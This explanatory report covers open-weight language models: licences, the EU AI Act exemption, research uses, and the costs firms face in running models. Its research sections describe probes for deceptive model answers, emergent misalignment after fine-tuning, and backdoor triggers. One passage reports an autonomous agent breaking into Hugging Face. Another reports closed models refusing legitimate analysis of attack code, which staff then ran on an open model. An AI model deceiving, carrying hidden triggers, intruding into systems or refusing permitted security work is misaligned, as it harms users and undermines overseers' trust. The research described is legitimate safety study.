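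Courts have not yet established whether copyright covers model weights. If it does not, a licence may bind only people who agreed to it, and not someone who got the files from a third party. Lambert says almost nobody complies with the display clauses for Llama and Kimi, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the Muse licence. The terms probably matter most to large cloud companies, which have lawyers, visible products and a lot to lose in court.

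### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal benefits to an open-source licence. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models, a group that includes nearly all large language models, to do the following:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can request;
- give information to businesses that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
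- publish a summary of the training content.

Companies outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but it must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. To qualify for the exemption, it must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. It does not have to publish the training data or code, so a model can qualify without meeting the OSI's definition. Nobel and colleagues call the Act's idea of openness oversimplified.

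The Act is stricter about licences. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded terms that limit a model to research, set a threshold on the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. That rules out Llama's licence and probably those of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open.

The exemption also excludes models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of text. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about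 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a third of the threshold.

The label saves a company below the limit the cost of documentation, legal advice and a European representative. It also reduces legal risk, since the Commission can fine companies that neglect these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Small developers gain more in proportion to their size, because much of the paperwork costs about the same regardless of company size.

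### Seven hard cases

The OSI's definition and the EU's rules on licences give different answers for several well-known models:

| Model | Released besides the weights | Licence | OSI definition | Licence fits EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Code for running it | Custom, with user limit and use policy | Fails on parts and terms | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | Technical report | MIT | Fails on parts | Yes |
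| gpt-oss | Code for running it | Apache 2.0 | Fails on parts | Yes |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | Most of the training data, some training code | Custom, with a guardrail clause | Close on parts, fails on terms | Doubtful |
| Olmo | Training data, training code, intermediate versions | Apache 2.0 | Meets it | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Technical report, supporting software | Custom, with revenue limits | Fails on parts and terms | Probably not |
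| Muse Spark Open | Code for running and fine-tuning it | Custom, with revenue limit and use policy | Fails on parts and terms | Probably not |

Only Olmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is open source in the full sense. Businesses can do nearly everything they might want with R1 and gpt-oss, including sell what they build. These models are much less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer in training. IBM's Granite models are in a similar position. IBM releases them under Apache 2.0, but an OSI presentation on the OSPO Alliance website (2025) lists them as non-compliant.

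Nemotron, from the chipmaker Nvidia, is the hardest case to classify. In 2025, Nvidia published most of the text used to train Nemotron Nano 2. The model's licence allows commercial use and modification, but it ends automatically if a user disables a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. Most users would never be affected by that clause, but it conflicts with the freedom to modify a system for any purpose.

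The code released with Muse Spark Open supports fast inference, fine-tuning and further training by trial and error, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). As with Kimi K3, outsiders can adapt the model but not reproduce it.

### Open-washing

Critics use "open-washing" to mean marketing a system as open while withholding the parts that people need to examine or reuse it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) says that companies do this to influence policymakers, regulators and customers. Meta has been the usual target, because Mark Zuckerberg promoted Llama as open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people typically don't consider Llama open source, since it has a restrictive licence and comes without training code. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* says that companies also want the AI Act's exemption for open-source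 models, although under the Commission's guidelines a model with a licence like Llama's doesn't qualify.

*Beyond the Binary* accepts that developers may have good reasons to withhold parts of a model, such as privacy or competition, but argues that they should state precisely what they are sharing. Some now do. Meta called Muse Spark Open "open-weight" in its announcement, and OpenAI used the same term for gpt-oss. Some commentators still blur the difference between open-weight and open source. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, wrote that Meta's model would "go open source".

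The OSI's definition has not settled what counts as open. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source for software, told FOSS Force (2025) that open-washing was still a problem a year later and that most AI companies had not accepted the OSI's authority. In the same article, Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry group OpenUK, said her organisation avoids the term "open source AI" where it can. She prefers to apply existing definitions separately to software, data and weights.

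The models people download have also become less transparent. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, and hired annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. That year, for the first time, people downloaded models without such disclosure more often than open-source ones.

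Part of the fall reflects a change in which models people use. Until late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of BERT-style models, which were often trained on public collections such as Wikipedia. Large text generators have since become far more popular, and their makers rarely publish the training data. A typical user in 2025 therefore knew less about a model's origins than one in 2022, but the figures do not show that the same developers became more secretive.

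*The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), cites a Mozilla report on the use of open models, in which half of the ten most-used models have an OSI-approved licence. Such a licence alone does not make a model open source. People can often use and adapt today's popular models with few legal worries, but they can seldom find out what data those models were trained on.

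## What released models let researchers do

Even without the training data, a model's weights allow many experiments that an API rules out. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mention well-known open-weight models. They found 258 papers that needed the weights, a few of them counted twice. Two thirds of these fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals and 27% compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. They also reviewed 137 papers that used closed models, including eight they had specifically sought out because they fine-tuned a model through an API. Nearly all the others only sent prompts and studied the answers.

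### Reading a model's internals

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a token, and search them for information. An API normally returns only the finished text. A common tool for the search is a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a set number, adds up the products and turns the total into a yes or a no. Researchers run the model on examples they have labelled, adjust the formula until it sorts most of them correctly, and test it on new ones.

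In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive answers, hoping to give AI systems a warning signal like a car's "check engine" light. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion weights, but were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on the reasoning versions. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and highest in the middle ones, so the difference between honest and deceptive answers seems to emerge partway through the computation. The researchers then repeatedly removed the pattern a probe had found and trained another probe on what remained. They found 20 separate patterns in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion.

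A probe may still have learned to detect something other than deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) questions whether a deceiving model must have any consistent internal sign of deception, and gives the example of a model that is an enormous table of stored answers. Some of those answers might mislead people, but the model would look them up in the same way as honest ones, so a probe would have nothing to detect. High accuracy on a set of staged lies does not guarantee the same accuracy on lies that were not staged.

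Other tests need only the probabilities a model gives to words the researcher chooses. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe one in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model with a basic grasp of physical objects should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is "clothes". They knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early API models, that let researchers look up the probability of any word.

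### Changing the weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, within limits. According to Miller and colleagues, OpenAI's service accepted a file of up to 512 megabytes and a handful of settings, and reported only a few measures of training progress. Customers could not use their own training methods or see what had changed inside the model.

Researchers can make discoveries through such a service. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used it to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. Researchers needed an open-weight model to explain this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with data such as bad medical advice, and showed that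 a very small change to one part of the network was enough. In a companion paper, the group found a pattern in the model's activations that accompanied the harmful answers. Removing it suppressed most of them, even in models fine-tuned on different data. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the researchers changed the pattern and saw the behaviour change.

### How LoRA made adaptation cheap

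Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes far more memory than running it, because the training software also stores running averages of past adjustments for each weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced a method that avoids most of this extra memory use. They tested it on GPT-3, which their employer, Microsoft, had access to.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a transformer's tables of weights, or matrices, unchanged and trains small additions to them:

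1. The software freezes the original matrix, W, so training cannot change it.
2. It adds two thin matrices beside W. The first, A, reduces the input to a very short list, and the second, B, expands that list to full length again. The length of the short list is called the rank.
3. For an input x, the model now computes Wx + BAx, usually with a fixed scaling factor on the second term. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.
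4. Training adjusts only A and B.
5. Afterwards the software can multiply B by A and add the result to W. The adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

The number of weights in LoRA's two thin matrices is the rank times the sum of the input and output lengths. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical length and uses a rank of 8. At that size, the full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, while LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

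The saving is greater in larger models. GPT-3's lists have 12,288 numbers, so one matrix holds about 151 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 4 trains 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, training about 19 million weights compared with the model's 175 billion. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA lost little quality. A BERT-style model with 355 million weights averaged 88.9 on the GLUE tests after full fine-tuning and 89.0 with LoRA, which trained only 0.8 million weights.

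Hu and colleagues suggested that LoRA works because adapting a model to a task requires only a simple change to its weights. To teach a model a lot of new material, such as another language, researchers usually still train most or all of the weights. Miller and colleagues found this kind of training in only 8% of the papers they studied, probably because it takes so much data and computing.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the frozen part takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, used a single chip for each fine-tuning run. Fine-tuned models can also compete with much larger models in a narrow field. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open-weight models on chemistry problems, and Miller and colleagues report that one of the models beat GPT-4 and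 Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

### Repeating an experiment

An experiment on a closed model may be impossible to repeat a few months later. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Critics pointed out that the original test contained only primes, so GPT-4 might simply have switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no". Researchers can no longer run a better test on the two GPT-3.5 versions because OpenAI has retired both.

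A chatbot can include hidden instructions, filters, web search and a memory of past conversations, any of which may change while the model stays the same. A researcher who sees a different answer can't tell which part produced it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without these additions and keep a copy for as long as they need it. Different chips and software can still alter the results slightly, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report which ones they used.

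Work on emergent misalignment has benefited from this stability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), published a year after Turner and colleagues' paper, tested the effect again with the same Qwen model, the same kind of rank-1 adapter and the data set that had produced the strongest misalignment. It also varied the size of the adapter and the order of training. Any difference from earlier results cannot be due to an unannounced update to the model.

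### Studying how a model learns

The finished weights contain what a model has learned, but not when it learned it or from which texts. This matters in a dispute about Qwen. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard test by 29 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21. Random rewards did not help Llama or Olmo models in the same way. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) offered an explanation. When given the first 60% of a test question, the Qwen model completed the rest word for word more than half the time, so it had probably seen the test in training. Outsiders cannot check whether it had, because Alibaba has not released the training data.

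EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia models to study how language models change during training. Most earlier research on this subject had relied on models that outsiders could not obtain. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a public collection of text. The group then trained all eight again on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from each model's training, along with software that shows exactly what text the model had been trained on by that point.

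Biderman and colleagues used Pythia for three experiments:

- They repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the models showed less gender bias on a standard test. The text differed only in its pronouns, so the pronouns must have caused the change.
- They tested whether models are more likely to memorise text from a particular stage of training, and found that they are not. A developer therefore cannot protect private information by placing it early in the data.
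- They compared how often terms appeared in the data with how well models handled tasks involving those terms. A link emerged about 45% of the way through training, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights.

The first experiment requires the data and training code, and the other two require the data and checkpoints. None would have been possible with Llama or Qwen.

Pythia is now old and small, but the Allen Institute's Olmo models offer similar materials for more recent designs, including a reasoning model, Olmo 3, from November 2025. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues took two checkpoints of an Olmo model with 1 billion weights, one saved after 2.3 trillion tokens of training and the other after 3 trillion, and fine-tuned both to follow instructions. The version with more training scored over 2% worse on several standard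 tests. Developers normally expect more training to help, and researchers with only the final weights could not have seen the problem.

The companies' models get far more downloads than the Allen Institute's, which had 14.8 million between August 2025 and March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen had 153.6 million in February 2026 alone. Downloads are a rough measure because automated software tests repeatedly fetch small models, which may partly explain why one of the smallest Pythia models had reached 13.4 million.

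### How much research uses open weights

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used, as opposed to merely mentioned or used to polish the text. Trained classifiers made that distinction, with an accuracy of about 89%. Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models, which are often applications, from papers that used several, which are often comparisons. These are the shares for the first half of 2026:

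| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |

About 72% of the papers used at least one open-weight family. In 2023, 80.9% of the papers that used a single family had used GPT.

Much of the shift is towards Chinese models. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that among 2026 papers that used only one model family, researchers at Chinese institutions chose a Chinese open-weight family in 37.1%, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. They chose other open-weight models slightly less often than other researchers did, so a general preference for open-weight models cannot explain the difference. Price, language and local habit may play a part. The estimate rests on incomplete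 records, because Dunivin had authors' affiliations for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that 78% of the large pretrained models adopted in science since 2019 were open-weight. This is little evidence about language models, because the study counted all kinds of models and 62% of the use it measured was of models that analyse images. Researchers customised open models in 40% of cases and closed models in 18%. From 2020 to 2023, however, use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open ones.

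None of these figures show that open weights led to more research. Language-model researchers became significantly more active on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. But ChatGPT, which was closed, had come out less than three months earlier, and *Structural Shifts in Institutional Participation and Collaboration* describes an unprecedented surge in AI preprints after ChatGPT's launch. At least some of the growth would therefore have happened without LLaMA.

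Better causal evidence comes from biology. In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues studied agreements from around 1999 that made certain genetically engineered mice much easier for American laboratories to obtain. Research using those mice grew relative to research using other engineered mice, and much of the growth came from newcomers and new lines of work. Language models lack a similar comparison group because Meta's release reached the whole field almost at once. The mouse study makes a similar effect plausible for language models but cannot show how large it is.

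### The gap in computing power

Researchers can download released weights for free, but they still have to pay for the chips to use them. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) showed that a university group could retrain the Pythia model with 1 billion weights on four chips in 18 days. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 20,000 times as much computation, so the same four chips would need nearly a thousand years. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. Most academics can therefore study a leading model only if a company allows it.

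Many laboratories can't afford even to run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would fill 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so in practice a laboratory would have to rent three eight-chip servers. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $1,700 a day, or $52,000 for a month of experiments. LoRA doesn't avoid this cost, because the frozen weights still have to fit in memory.

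Scientists mostly use models much smaller than the new ones being built. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights, and that the average newly built model was 6.9 times as large as the average adopted one. Papers that used a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjustment for field and year. This correlation may not be causal, because well-funded groups can afford larger models and may attract more citations anyway.

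A small model is good enough for many purposes, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* advises social scientists to start with one and check its results. Relying on a small model is riskier when the model itself is the subject of the research. A laboratory that could run only the 1.5-billion-weight models in Boxo and colleagues' experiment would have concluded that probes cannot detect deception. Biderman and colleagues would have missed the effect of term frequency if they had tested no models larger than 1 billion weights.

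### Would better access to closed models be enough?

Companies could keep their weights private and still give researchers more than an ordinary API does, by offering free credits, keeping old versions available, and letting approved researchers read activations remotely. This would spare universities the cost of hardware and let them study the strongest models, most of which are closed. Some research needs little more than the ability to prompt a model. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to show that a system can do something at all, to produce a mathematical proof that others can check, and to study how real products affect people.

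The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart already let researchers read the activations of large open-weight models remotely, on shared computers, at no charge. A company could build the same service for a closed model, but these two exist because their operators could download the weights without negotiating with the developer. Open weights also let researchers move their work elsewhere if a service shuts down.

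Companies also have reasons to withhold deeper access, which Miller and colleagues note could expose trade secrets. They can withdraw access they once gave, as happened with GPT-3's detailed probabilities, and Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that guaranteed lasting access to old versions. A company that approves each researcher may favour friendly ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already sought a say over what outside evaluators publish.

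*Position* (2025) proposes a compromise requiring leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their closed models. It cites more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies based on LLaMA derivatives, and says that several of the resulting techniques later proved useful on closed models. Without a comparison group, the count cannot show how many of those studies would have gone ahead with another model. Small analogs would take few resources to study, but they might lack the behaviour that worries people in the full-sized system.

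Structured access could replace downloadable weights for many evaluations and some work on internals, provided that companies guaranteed fixed versions and let researchers publish freely. It is poorly suited to developing new training or compression methods, which requires control over the whole process, and to repeating an experiment after the company has stopped supporting the model. Most university laboratories would benefit more from subsidised computing for open-weight models than from credits for closed ones, but researchers who want to know whether a particular closed model is safe still need access to that model.

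## What released models let developers and firms do

A firm that downloads a model gets the same control over it as a researcher, but its customers expect the product to work every day. A developer can often add AI to a product in an afternoon by using a closed model's API. An open-weight model can be just as quick to add if another company runs it. A firm that runs the model itself gets more privacy and control, but has to do the work an API provider would otherwise do.

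### Benefits and burdens

Privacy is a common reason to run a released model instead of using an API. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, that anything sent to an API leaves the organisation's network and depends on the provider's security. A hospital can instead run downloaded weights on its own machine, with no internet connection.

Downloaded weights also stay the same, so a bank that has checked a model's answers to 5,000 test questions doesn't have to repeat the work when the provider replaces the model. The bank can fine-tune its copy by any method and keep the result. If it would rather not run the model itself, it can often choose among several hosts, companies that run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access. Kimi K3 offers less choice, because its licence requires the larger hosts to reach an agreement with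 Moonshot.

The owner of a closed model also decides which requests to refuse. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff asked leading closed models to analyse the captured attack code, but the models' safety rules blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis on their own machines with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

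Closed models can also provide some of these benefits. Lu and colleagues note that some sellers offer a private copy that doesn't change unexpectedly and runs in a cloud the customer has approved. That may satisfy a bank's auditors, but the bank normally loses the model when the contract ends.

A firm that runs its own copy of a model has to find the hardware, install security updates and repair the system whenever it fails. Downloaded files can contain malicious code, and someone may have trained the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts compliance as an advantage of closed models, whose sellers typically include security audits, support for American health-privacy rules and an option not to store customers' data.

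Using a released model also shifts legal risk to the firm. The MIT and Apache licences offer no warranty, whereas several large sellers of closed models promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over the models' output. In the EU, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this generally happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

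A firm can choose how much of the burden to accept:

| Arrangement | Who handles the data | Who can change the model | Who keeps it running | How the firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The provider | The provider | The provider | Per token |
| Open-weight model from a shared host | The host | The host, but the firm can take the same weights elsewhere | The host | Per token |
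| Open-weight model on a rented server | The firm, on someone else's machine | The firm | Both | Per hour |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own server | The firm | The firm | The firm | For hardware, power and staff |

### From download to product

Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) ("In the past seven months, American open models have 'copied China's homework'"), it has about 30 billion weights, and Meta designed it for tasks such as coding and operating other software on a user's own machine. An insurance broker, for example, might want to use it to draft replies to customers' letters, which contain medical and financial details.

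The broker first downloads the weights. Stored at two bytes each, as is common, they total 60 gigabytes and take about eight minutes to download at one gigabit per second. The broker should then try the model on a few hundred old letters before spending any more. If the drafts are hopeless, a different model will probably help more than fine-tuning.

Sixty gigabytes is too much for the memory of an ordinary graphics card, so the next step is compression. The most common method is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. The software takes a small block of weights, say 32 of them, and finds the largest, ignoring minus signs. If that is 0.70, the software divides it by 7 to get a step of 0.10, then rounds each weight to a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. For four of the weights, the result might be:

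| Original weight | Stored number | Weight the model then uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 |
| −0.50 | −5 | −0.50 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 |

Each stored number fits into 4 bits instead of 16. The step takes another 16 bits, but all 32 weights share it, so it adds only half a bit to each. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model shrinks from 60 gigabytes to about 17, which is consistent with the under 20 gigabytes that 华尔街见闻 reports for compressed versions of Glimmer. Rounding to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy a little, and going much lower reduces it more. This method would shrink Kimi K3 less, because Moonshot's own files already take up only about half a byte per weight.

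The broker may not have to do the compression itself. Volunteers convert popular models to GGUF, a file format for running them on ordinary computers, and post the results on Hugging Face. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which the Qwen team published only 54. A firm that uses a volunteer's version saves some work but must also trust someone it doesn't know.

The broker next fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old letters paired with the replies its staff approved, and sets aside another 500 pairs for testing. It freezes the compressed weights and trains small LoRA matrices beside them, a method called QLoRA. A single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory should be enough. If the run takes ten hours on a rented chip at $4 an hour, it costs $40, far less than paying someone to remove bad examples from the letters.

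Fine-tuning works better for traits such as tone and format than for facts that change. To supply the terms of a customer's policy, the broker's software should search a database and add the relevant passage to the model's instructions, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This also works with a closed model. Lu and colleagues describe a Singaporean agency that uses a purchased model this way to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter, keeping both the model and the data in a controlled environment.

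The broker still has to connect the model to its email, restrict who can see which records, and have an employee approve each draft. When Meta releases a better version of Glimmer, the old LoRA matrices won't fit the new weights, so the broker must either repeat the fine-tuning and tests or stay with the older model.

### The cost of running a model

A firm that rents a server to run a model pays for every hour, even when no one is using it. Suppose the server costs $20 an hour and can produce 2,000 tokens a second across all users. That is 7.2 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $20 ÷ 7.2 = $2.78 if the server always runs at full capacity. At 10% use, it produces only 720,000 tokens an hour, and a million tokens cost $27.78.

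The firm could buy the tokens instead. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) ("Hugging Face report") gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The $20 server is cheaper than buying GLM-5.2 tokens only above about 63% use (2.78 ÷ 4.40), but cheaper than buying Fable 5 tokens above about 6%. A firm leaving an expensive closed model may therefore think its own server is a bargain when it could save much more by paying a host to run the open model. It also has to check that the cheaper model is good enough for its work. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a test of designing web pages, but that is weak evidence that it would write good insurance letters.

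Actual rents for a large model are higher than $20. SitePoint puts one Nvidia H200, a chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, at $3.50 to $4.50 an hour from the specialist providers Lambda and CoreWeave, and at about $4.50 to $6.00 from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of 700 billion weights at one byte each, and cost between $28 and $48 an hour. The speeds below are assumptions, since the true figure depends on the model, the software and the length of the texts:

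| Rent per hour | Tokens per second when full | Cost per million, full | Cost per million, 10% use | Use needed to beat $4.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2,000 | $2.78 | $27.80 | 63% |
| $28 | 2,000 | $3.89 | $38.90 | 88% |
| $48 | 2,000 | $6.67 | $66.70 | Impossible |
| $28 | 5,000 | $1.56 | $15.60 | 35% |
| $48 | 5,000 | $2.67 | $26.70 | 61% |

These sums leave out the tokens a model reads, which an API also charges for and a server spends part of its time processing. They also leave out staff. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year adds about $17 for every hour the server runs, which nearly doubles the hourly cost of the $20 server.

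Few firms can keep a server busy. Even one that runs at full capacity, but only during a 40-hour working week, is in use just 24% of the time. Engineers at the American insurer GEICO warn in *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* that at 25% use, the real cost per token is about four times the estimate for a full server. They add that overestimating use matters most for internal tools, experiments and services with sudden bursts of traffic, where self-hosting can look easiest to justify. IntuitionLabs' *Hosted AI APIs vs Self-Hosted Models* (2026) models costs from $0.21 to $15.25 per million tokens, depending on use, and concludes that no single break-even point applies to everyone.

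A host can fill its machines by combining customers. Ten firms that would each use a tenth of a server can share one, especially if they are busy at different times. Handling requests simultaneously also makes the chips more productive, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token and can often use one reading for many customers' requests. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, argues that most models can't keep a dedicated chip busy, which favours shared services. Renting by the token is therefore the sensible choice for most firms that want a large open-weight model. They give up keeping their data in-house but can still change hosts.

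A firm with strict privacy rules can rent a whole chip without running its own data centre. The AI Engineer, in *Should You Self-Host Inference?*, puts an Nvidia H100 from a managed provider at about $4 an hour, or $3 with a longer commitment. Renting one around the clock at $4 an hour costs about $35,000 a year, roughly the price of the chip, so a firm with steady, heavy use would do better to buy.

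Small models can be affordable even when they are used little. If the broker runs its 17-gigabyte version of Glimmer on a $4,000 workstation that lasts three years, the hardware costs less than $4 a day, though the broker still needs someone to look after the machine.

### What developers report

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a global survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. The research firm conducted the survey with Mozilla in May 2026. Of these developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones.

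Developers who used open models were less likely to have one in a live product (51%) than those who used closed models (63%). The gap is smaller among all respondents, because more of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%). About 40% of all respondents had an open model in a live product, and about 45% had a closed one. Some of the gap may also arise because open models are free to download, so more people try them out of curiosity without putting them in a product.

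Mozilla's report lists the difficulties that 1,411 developers named. The regional figures below leave out Oceania and Eastern Europe, where the samples were too small to be reliable:

| Difficulty | All | Lowest region | Highest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or computing | 27% | 25%, Western Europe and Israel | 29%, Greater China |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% | 18%, Greater China | 39%, South Asia |
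| Maintenance and updates | 24% | 18%, Greater China | 31%, South America |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% | 11%, East Asia outside Greater China | 30%, South America |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% | 16%, North America | 31%, South Asia |
| Model not good enough | 17% | 13%, Greater China | 22%, South Asia |

Only 12% reported no major challenges. Worries about security are consistent with using open models for privacy, since a firm that keeps its data in-house has to protect it there.

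SlashData concludes that poor tools for running open models, rather than a shortage of money, are the main obstacle to putting them into production. In its data from 954 professional developers, the share of closed-model users who had one in production rose from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000. The share for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better with open models too.

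That reasoning is plausible but incomplete. Large companies may already have contracts with closed-model sellers, or legal departments that prefer a supplier they can hold responsible. Cost is also the most common complaint, although Mozilla reports that developers who gave up on open models complained about it no more than those who stayed, and mentioned operational problems more often. Better tools would probably help, but the survey can't show that they would close the gap.

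### Small models and what downloads measure

Most downloads are of models far smaller than Glimmer. The AI Wire, summarising Hugging Face's figures for the summer of 2026, reports that models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. According to 华尔街见闻, these shares cover only models whose size is known. Models above 70 billion weights made up 3% of downloads in 2026, so the pattern isn't due only to earlier years, when large models were rare.

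Many of the small models do something other than write text. One of the most popular, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can find sentences with a similar meaning. Users and automated systems downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months. The broker might use such a model to find the right clause in a policy before Glimmer drafts the reply. Friedman found that, among the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026, text generators accounted for 17.6% of downloads and models for search and comparison for about 28%.

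Small models also get more downloads partly because developers publish far more of them. Hugging Face (2026) cites a comparison of the ten most popular models in each size class, in which a typical model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as one with over 100 billion. It also reports that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The average rose much more because a minority of people had begun downloading very large models, while the sizes everyone else downloaded changed little.

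Download counts also don't show how much a model is used. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, including requests for information about a file that don't fetch it. A program that reloads a small model for each of 100 daily tests can add 100 downloads a day, while a host that fetches Kimi K3 once and serves 10,000 customers may add only one. Friedman points out that a downloaded model may never run, or may answer billions of requests.

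Download counts show fairly well which models developers build into software, but they do not measure how many people use a model or how much computing it accounts for. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights for each token, over a thousand times as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has in total, so a few large models can easily account for more computing than a much larger number of small ones. The same caution applies to Longpre and colleagues, who used downloads to trace influence across 851,000 models.

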